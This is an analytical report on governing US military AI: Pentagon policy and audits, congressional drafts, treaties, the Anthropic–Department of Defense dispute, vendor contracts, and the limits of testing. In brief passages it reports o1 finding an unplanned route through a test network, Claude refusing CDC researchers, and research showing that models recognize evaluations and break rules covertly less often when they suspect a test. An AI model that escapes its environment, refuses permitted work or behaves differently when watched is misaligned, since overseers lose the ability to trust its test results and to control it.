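In May 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks added six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, users' trust in AI, safeguards throughout a product's life, requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. KJZZ quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's October 2026 audit, as saying of the tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day ..."

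A 2022 strategy divided this work into 64 efforts, and 29 of them (45 percent) were still incomplete nearly four years later, in April 2026, according to a Military Times report on the audit. The count does not show how important the unfinished efforts are, since a training course and a testing standard would each count as one.

GAO auditors selected one AI use case from each of ten military services, agencies and other components and questioned an official about each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Most of the projects had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets, but four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations.

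Finding risks is part of the job, so it is not necessarily a bad sign that six of the ten did. It would be more worrying if the other four had never looked. The uncertainty about monitoring is harder to excuse. Czyz said that some of the projects were at an early stage, but engineers have to build in the means of monitoring before deployment.

Ten selected projects cannot show what share of the department's 378 reported use cases have the same problems. The survey also relied on officials to describe their own work, which they had reason to present favorably, so their admissions are more credible than their claims of compliance.

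The Responsible AI Working Council, where components discuss problems with the guidance, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had taken up the staff's time. During the gap, four components ran into difficulties that more cooperation could have eased. The council has met since, but it had no charter setting out its members' duties or how often it must meet.

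The responsible AI division, which runs the council, has three of its ten posts filled. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the others while the central AI office was restructuring. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing needs. At a hearing in May 2025, Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, had said that the department had plenty of leading officials but too little clarity about "who is responsible for what".

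### The case for speed

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy treats delay as a danger. If a rival fields better AI first, American troops could lose battles and lives while theirs awaits approval. The strategy therefore tells officials to weigh such risks as they would in wartime, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. On a plain reading, these include many of the department's own rules on AI.

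The White House also makes a moral argument in Trump's memorandum. It says competitors are deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties, so American restraint would leave the field to less careful governments. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic and autonomous systems. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The article gives an estimate that drones account for about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, where drone designs quickly become obsolete.

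Under a memorandum on defending against drones, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the Department of War's announcement. Lawyers should therefore generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. An official who refuses a request to use such a weapon must write down the reason, but the announcement mentions no such duty for an official who approves a request.

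Some of these requirements add little work, because components need not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Slow approval can reduce safety if it leaves a base undefended or leads units to improvise.

The argument depends on how quickly people notice a mistake and whether they can undo it. When a faulty drone interceptor misses its target, the crew sees it and engineers can correct the next version, so more use may make the weapon safer. An agent that spreads through a classified network may do irreversible damage before anyone notices, but the strategy favors speed for both systems.

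The department adopted its responsible AI approach partly to get AI into use faster, on the theory that soldiers will use a system sooner if they trust it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI".

### Whether the rules reach the laboratory

A model can escape its builders' control before anyone fields it. OpenAI's o1, for example, found an unplanned route through the test network during a pre-release exercise. Many of the American rules begin to apply only later in a project.

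For the largest weapons programs, the autonomy directive's first senior review comes just before a decision point called Milestone B. For others, it comes after the preliminary design review that ends the phase of maturing the technology and reducing risk. Everything before that is science and technology work, including laboratory research, early versions and field experiments. Michael Horowitz, who then headed the office responsible for the directive, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the policy "does not, does not, cover S&T". His description is somewhat narrower than the directive's wording, which covers the "design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding, and employment" of these weapons.

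One newer rule, a software instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, does apply during development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. These requirements could catch a coding agent that slips a flaw into a weapon's software, but they do not limit how a team trains a new model or what tools it gives the model during tests.

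| Rule | Its force | Does it apply to a model in the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy directive: senior review | Binding policy, with a waiver | No |
| Autonomy directive: testing duties | Binding policy | Only for weapons, and apparently not in early research |
| Ethical principles of 2020 | Binding for AI in weapons through the directive, otherwise a memo | Yes for design, but the ability to switch off is required only for deployed systems |
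| Tenets of 2021 | Memo | Yes, as guidance |
| Trump's 2026 memorandum | Binding on agencies | Unclear, since its main standard covers AI that agencies "adopt" |
| Software instruction of 2026 | Binding instruction | Yes, for code that AI writes |

One reason to exempt early research from review is that researchers try many designs that never become weapons, and three of the department's most senior officials could not review them all. The gap does little harm for most weapons, because a missile on a workbench cannot act by itself. It is more serious for an AI agent with network access, which has the same abilities in a test as in use if its test network connects to other systems. Reviewing those connections would take far less time than reviewing the whole project, but none of the public rules in the table specifically requires such a review.

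### What Congress may put into law

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense authorization bill that would turn some of this policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Reed and Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

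The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and makes it more specific. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or stop it. The system would need fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control and would have to give the people controlling it adequate monitoring data. The draft would also write the directive's existing review process into law, set testing criteria, require records of how systems select targets and create a central repository for incidents.

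A separate clause would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not cover the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have forbidden.

The biggest change would be that the Secretary, who can revise the directive, could not revise a statute and could waive its requirements only if Congress allowed it. The statute's specific duties would also give auditors something to check, such as whether a project has a working way to terminate its system.

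These rules are not a complete answer. Mysyshyn objected to relying on an approval button because one person could nominally supervise hundreds of drones without being able to follow what they do. Manual control also makes less sense for a software agent than for an aircraft. Staff can take over flying a drone, but with an agent they may only be able to cut off its access and repair what it has changed. Duties that refer to operators and controllers fit a fielded weapon better than a model that engineers are still training.

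After committee approval, the two chambers must still agree on one text and the president must sign it before the bill becomes law. In early December the bill still appeared unfinished, and no final version of its AI provisions seems to have been public. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the bill would support Hegseth's new command. The command is separate from the control requirements, so those doubts are weak evidence about whether the requirements will survive.

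Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo that sets October 1, 2027, as the date for the command to begin initial operations. Under the memo, if Congress does not pass legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command could therefore start building autonomous weapons at scale while the main limits on them are still the department's own rules.

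### Other countries and treaties

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies during the weapon's "study, development, acquisition or adoption", so it begins earlier than the American senior review and can cover laboratory work.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews new weapons under its own policy. The autonomy directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

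Article 36 is about lawful use and only indirectly about control. A weapon that its operators cannot aim at a specific military target is indiscriminate and therefore illegal, so some uncontrollable weapons would fail the review. A planning tool or chatbot that behaves strangely is usually not a weapon, so Article 36 does not require anyone to review it. States do not have to publish their findings, so outsiders cannot check how carefully a secret review was done.

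Europe's main AI laws leave out military systems. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a company builds them. A company that sells the same model to hospitals must still follow the act for that use. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defense and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. European governments can still set their own rules for how their forces use AI.

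Britain has done this through a Ministry of Defence rulebook, JSP 936, published in November 2024. It sets mandatory directions for AI across the armed forces and the ministry, and makes named senior officers responsible for carrying them out. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) is a public account of those officers' work. It also describes a panel of experts that has advised on the ethics of defense AI since 2021. The panel can challenge the ministry but cannot veto a project. Like the American directive, JSP 936 is an internal policy, so the ministry can change it without new legislation.

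China has published positions on military AI but little about how its armed forces review their own projects. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, act without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature is close to the definition of emergent behavior. If a weapon had to have all five features to be banned, a developer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping also agreed with President Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

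UN talks in Geneva have not produced binding rules on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, the American and Russian delegations had several safeguards removed from a draft, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which summarizes a Washington Post report. One safeguard would have required a person to verify AI-identified military targets before a strike. Others would have required weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably".

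Removing the word "predictably" weakens the draft's protection against loss of control. A duty to verify every target can be difficult to meet in missile defense, where crews may have only seconds to respond, but negotiators could have made an exception for such systems, as the American directive does.

Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian account of the same report, describes about 15 hours of closed bargaining on the last day. The two delegations had around ten lawyers each, twice as many as other countries, and proposed changes faster than smaller delegations could respond. The draft was only advisory. Governments were to meet again in Geneva in November to decide whether to give the talks a formal mandate or move toward a treaty. The talks work by consensus, so any participating state can block an agreement. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

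## What changes when private companies supply the model

Rules on military AI bind governments, but private companies build most of the models that governments now want for classified work. When a government buys a model instead of developing its own, the people who trained it work for the company rather than the government, and few of them are allowed to see what the model does on a classified network.

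### From contract to classified network

Much of what the public knows about this arrangement comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued the Department of Defense in March 2026 over the consequences of a dispute about how the military could use them. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Claude reached government systems, and the department did not contest most of those facts. The order's account covers only one supplier, and others may work differently.

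The department can contract with a model's developer or with another company that builds the model into its own product. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, came to the department in March 2025 through partner companies' platforms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of purchases at the department and three other agencies, found that agencies buy some AI as a product and some as a service, in which the vendor keeps supplying the outputs. A vendor can generally change or withdraw a service it runs, but not a copy of a model it has handed over.

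Before signing a contract, officials know only what the company publishes or agrees to tell them about a model's training. They can't work out the rest later from the weights, which hold no readable record of the training data.

Anthropic then delivers the model to the department or its main contractor for installation. The department and outside cloud companies test the model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback.

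Once the model is installed, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model, which goes through testing again before it replaces the old one. Anthropic's lack of access protects the department against sabotage by the supplier, but it also removes a possible safeguard. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in Claude, it could warn the department and offer a replacement, but only the government could switch off the installed copy.

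The department may then adapt the model to classified data. The simplest way is to supply classified documents along with each question, which leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, changes them. A fine-tuned model may reproduce passages from its training data, so officials would probably have to classify the new weights, and the supplier's uncleared staff could no longer examine them. There might then be nobody who knows about both the supplier's original training and the department's additions. The supplier would also have run its safety tests on a slightly different model, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals.

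In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) predicts that classified AI will diverge permanently from commercial AI and develop abilities that outsiders cannot measure. The paper is a single-author preprint that makes sweeping claims about the whole industry, but fine-tuning on secret data could plausibly start such a split.

Finally, cleared staff use the model, and Anthropic cannot see their prompts. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that records a risk score for prompts but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot read the scores, so they help identify a problem only if somebody on the government side looks at them.

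### The dispute over usage limits

Anthropic's contracts included a usage policy, a list of things customers agreed not to do with Claude. By January 2026 the policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, among other things, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly whether the department followed them.

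In fall 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing a wider deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months trading emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

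On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that the threats were inconsistent, because using the act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

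Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the designation on March 3. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

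Michael had justified the designation in a memo by arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during military operations. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment.

Hegseth had acted under two laws, which led to two cases with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law in that case, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. An Anthropic spokesperson welcomed the ruling and said the company remained focused on working productively with the government, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

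The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. It was enough that Claude's training could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

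The two courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. The appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it accepted the department's fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. Lin noted that the agency had been using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals court also cited a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. In the California record, an unnamed executive made this comment to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection.

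Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, but the department can exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the second law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. He was generalizing from only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

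The appeals court was right that training can affect what a model does long after its maker has lost access to it. But this is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. This is therefore a better reason to test every company's models than to distrust one company.

### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is about democratic authority: voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out a technology executive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, makes a milder version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and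 decline its business, but argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty by reserving control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on.

Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would be a poor way to control a weapon, since the person answering might know little about the operation and have only minutes to decide. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

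Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that he based his proposed limits on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. The company believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

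These two limits have different justifications. The limit on autonomous weapons, like a crane's maximum load, is based on what the machine can safely do. The department could answer it with test results showing that Claude was reliable enough. The surveillance limit also depends on a political judgment about what a democracy should allow. The government's argument is stronger here, because a company has no special authority to make that judgment for everyone.

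A use can be lawful even if the model is likely to do it badly, and the law might not forbid it until somebody has shown the danger. The supplier often has the best evidence of that danger because it has watched the model fail in training.

Neither side's principle requires it to do business with the other. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. Whether the government may punish a supplier for refusing its terms is a harder question. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If Anthropic is right, suppliers will have a reason to keep quiet about their models' weaknesses, which would make loss of control harder to prevent.

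### The agreements with eight companies

On May 1, with Anthropic shut out, the U.S. Department of War announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Not all eight are rival model developers. Oracle, for example, mainly provides cloud computing.

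The agreements cover two levels of classified network. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that Impact Level 6 networks hold information classified up to Secret. Impact Level 7 is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

The companies agreed to "lawful operational use". In his January strategy, Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The announcement gave no terms for individual companies, so the public cannot tell from it who must report a fault, who may inspect the logs or whether a supplier can withdraw a model.

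OpenAI has described more of its terms than most companies. It announced an agreement with the department on February 28, the day after Hegseth's move against Anthropic. A March 2 update to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) added an explicit ban on using the company's tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The company also said in February that it would run the model in the cloud with its own safety software, and that its engineers and safety researchers with clearances would be involved.

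| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI, by its own account | Eight companies, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses ruled out | Mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare | Mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, high-stakes automated decisions | None announced beyond unlawful use |
| Supplier's safeguards | Training, and a monitor that scores prompts but cannot block them | Safety software that OpenAI runs | Not announced |
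| Supplier's staff | Company cleared to Top Secret, but unable to see prompts | Cleared engineers and safety researchers | Not announced |

OpenAI appears in two columns because it also signed an agreement in May, and the public does not know whether its earlier terms carried over to that agreement. If they did, OpenAI would have a better chance than Anthropic of noticing a problem. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information. He was criticizing a rival that had just won business from the customer he was losing, but outsiders cannot check either company's account without the full contract.

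The department says it wants several suppliers to avoid depending on one. This should make it easier to switch off a faulty model, because staff could use another, but it also gives testers more models to understand when they already have a lot to track. In its first five months, more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, which began as an unclassified platform, and they deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. The department has since added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, according to ExecutiveGov.

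### OpenAI's principles

On July 8, OpenAI published principles for working with national security and law enforcement agencies and introduced them in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The company will not support mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, or high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment and accountability. It does not rule out intelligence work or offensive military operations.

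The principles allow more autonomy in weapons than this summary suggests. OpenAI does not require a person to decide on each action, but people must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the area and the duration. This resembles the department's autonomy directive, which also allows autonomous weapons. Yet OpenAI also said its contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", in a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contract wording seems stricter than the principles, unless "direct" has a narrow meaning.

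OpenAI promises to help design tools that make it practical for people to review a system, intervene and deactivate it. It also says it should not deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use. Under its commitments, high-risk deployments should be open to government overseers with enough authority, expertise and access, and may need audit logs or software that detects misuse.

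OpenAI accepts that it may have limited visibility in highly sensitive settings. Its promise then depends on government overseers, and a waived special access program has very few of them. Its principles are company policy, so OpenAI can revise them. Its main sanction is to narrow, suspend or end a partnership, but it would first have to learn that something was wrong.

### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

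The government can also examine some models before they reach most customers. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers may let agencies test advanced models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director leads the development of a classified set of tests, which also determine when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies may build on the work of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The center already has voluntary agreements to test companies' models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

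A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to A&O Shearman. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that participants may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Officials could therefore learn more about the model's training than they would from an ordinary purchase, but the public may learn little because the tests are classified.

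Under the order, test results cannot block a model's release. Strong hacking abilities make it a covered model, which brings a request for early access, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The government does have other ways to apply pressure. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that expects similar treatment after a worrying result has a reason not to volunteer for testing.

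The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow and that the review may be too short. The review may also miss the risk of losing control of a model, because testing how well it can attack a network shows what it could do if misused, but not necessarily whether it would act without instructions. Testers also examine the developer's model, not the version that the department later adapts to secret data.

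### The gap between clearance and understanding

Suppose the AI agent that sorts maintenance records and leaves notes for itself runs on a commercial model. The engineer who finds the notes has a clearance but did not train the model. A researcher at the supplier may have seen the same behavior during training and know its cause, but may lack a clearance. Even a cleared researcher could not describe the logs to uncleared colleagues.

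Clearing more of the supplier's staff would help, but it can be slow. Anthropic got its Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects, after 18 months of vetting. Developers can replace a model several times in that period. A facility clearance also does not clear every employee, so the specialist who understands a particular fault may not be cleared.

The engineer could try to reproduce the behavior on an unclassified copy of the model, using invented maintenance records, and send the resulting logs to the supplier. That works only if the behavior does not depend on the secret data or tools. She would also need time, and permission to share the results.

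A government can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Grogan argues that holding the weights frees a government from a vendor's policies and from the limits of personnel clearance. Outside researchers can study the published weights but not the department's additions, and the department may have no supplier under contract to help when the model misbehaves.

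GAO reported in April that the department and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked. Officials said their policies did not require it, and all four agencies agreed to change that. Most agencies must publish an inventory of how they use AI, but the department is exempt, so an outside expert who finds a flaw in a model may not know which military projects rely on it.

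In August 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced an initiative to give oversight bodies skills and tools for understanding how governments use AI. This could help auditors and lawmakers who have access to secret projects but little technical training. But they would be learning to judge AI from a company that sells it, so they would also need advice from people with no stake in the sale.

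## How tests look for behaviour nobody intended

A rule or a contract can limit what an AI system may do, but only testing shows whether the system stays within the limit. Testing works best for failures that somebody has already imagined. Testers can't write a specific test for emergent behaviour they haven't foreseen, so they have to try the system in many situations and watch for anything odd. How well they can do that depends on how far the project has progressed.

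### From the laboratory to the field

The US military normally tests a system in two stages before fielding it and may keep checking it afterwards. In the first, developmental testing, engineers from the contractor and the government try the system under controlled conditions to find and fix faults. They can run one situation thousands of times, change a single detail and see what happens, which makes this the best stage for examining a strange result. But the engineers choose the situations, so they may never try one that triggers unintended behaviour.

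In operational testing, troops use the system under realistic conditions, and people independent of its developers judge the results. Tired operators, bad weather and enemy jamming can combine in ways they would not in a laboratory. The trials are few because each may occupy crews, aircraft and a test range for days. Federal law keeps a major weapons program at a low rate of production until its initial operational testing is complete, so the military can try out a few aircraft before it buys hundreds. Software has no real equivalent of that limit, since a technician can copy a finished model to every user at once.

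Monitoring a system after it is fielded covers the widest range of situations and is the most likely to expose a rare fault. But the fault then occurs in a real operation, and someone has to be looking for it. Some officials in GAO's October audit could not promise that anyone would be.

These methods work less well for systems that learn. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, criticize the scale the department uses to judge a technology's maturity. It runs from level 1, where scientists have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the system has worked successfully in operation. A model could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a vision system trained mostly on desert images may struggle in a jungle. Mechanical parts usually fail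 in predictable ways, so one successful demonstration reveals much more about an engine than about a model. A model's performance can also drift after it enters service, especially if engineers retrain it on new data.

The autonomy directive requires realistic testing of weapons but does not cover chatbots and office agents. Some developers now test earlier than the military's rules require. OpenAI has introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from being released to the company's own staff.

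### The independent test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after complaints that weak tests were letting poor weapons into service. The office sets policies for the military services' own test teams, oversees testing for the major programs, and reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. This lets someone with no stake in buying a weapon tell lawmakers if it does not work.

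In a memo of May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support within seven days. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his explanation that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

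Sources put the office's earlier size at anywhere from 82 civilians on staff to 126 authorized civilian positions, but they agree that it fell to 30 and partly recovered to 45. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the cyber assessment program, the unit whose work is closest to testing AI agents, fell from ten civilian posts to five and was back to nine by January 2026. The land warfare unit fell from 19 to four and had regained only one post.

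The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished testing or cancellation. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the list in February 2026 included only 15 of about 110 active programs on a fast-track route for buying new capabilities, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The office's staff warned that the military services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

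GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. It identified a risk that flawed weapons would reach troops but did not confirm a case. Hegseth had openly accepted such a risk in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But an undetected fault becomes an operational risk as soon as troops use the system.

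Classified programs may be the worst affected. GAO asked whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure that the office oversees these programs, and whether it needs more secure workspace to do so. Testers need a secure room as well as the right clearance to open classified files.

The public now also sees less of the office's work. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, August 2026) reported that the office had removed its reports from public view, including some that had been available for years, and that readers now need a department access card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That fear is reasonable, since facts that are harmless separately can be harmful when combined. But two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross,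 replied that publication helps ensure the military fixes critical deficiencies, and the law requires the office to publish its annual reports.

### What a clean test record proves

Even a well-staffed office faces a limit that comes from arithmetic. Suppose a system fails at random with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

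(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in twenty.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate the record leaves open | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
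|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 1 |

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate may be far below 1 percent, or zero, but the trials cannot show that. If each of GenAI.mil's first 1.3 million users tried a new feature once, a 1 percent failure rate would produce 13,000 failures.

Small tests also miss fairly common faults. If the agent that sorts maintenance records leaves its unexpected notes in 1.5 percent of runs, a team that ran it only 50 times would have a 47 percent chance of seeing none.

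The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a team reaches 300 trials by running ten scenarios 30 times each, and the system's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario. The team then has roughly ten independent trials and cannot rule out a failure rate as high as about 26 percent.

A larger problem is that the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 5 percent of real uses involve situations that nobody tried, the system could fail in every one of them without contradicting the test results. The overall failure rate could then reach nearly 6 percent, or about 595 failures in 10,000 uses instead of 100. More trials under the same conditions would hardly help, because they would not cover the untested 5 percent.

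Strictly, the count also returns to zero whenever engineers change the model. Results for the old version are still useful evidence about the new one, but the formula excludes them. A team that meets Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting a new commercial model has to gather most of its evidence in that time.

### Models that recognize a test

A frontier model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. If it behaves differently as a result, 300 trials without unintended behaviour may provide no evidence of how it will behave in the next 300 real uses.

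In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both and asked how likely each was to be a test. Their results imply that, given one random example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the human baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro is several generations old, so current models may do better.

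There is evidence that recognizing a test can change what a model does. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), found that models covertly broke rules less often when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. A good result may therefore be partly due to the model recognizing the test.

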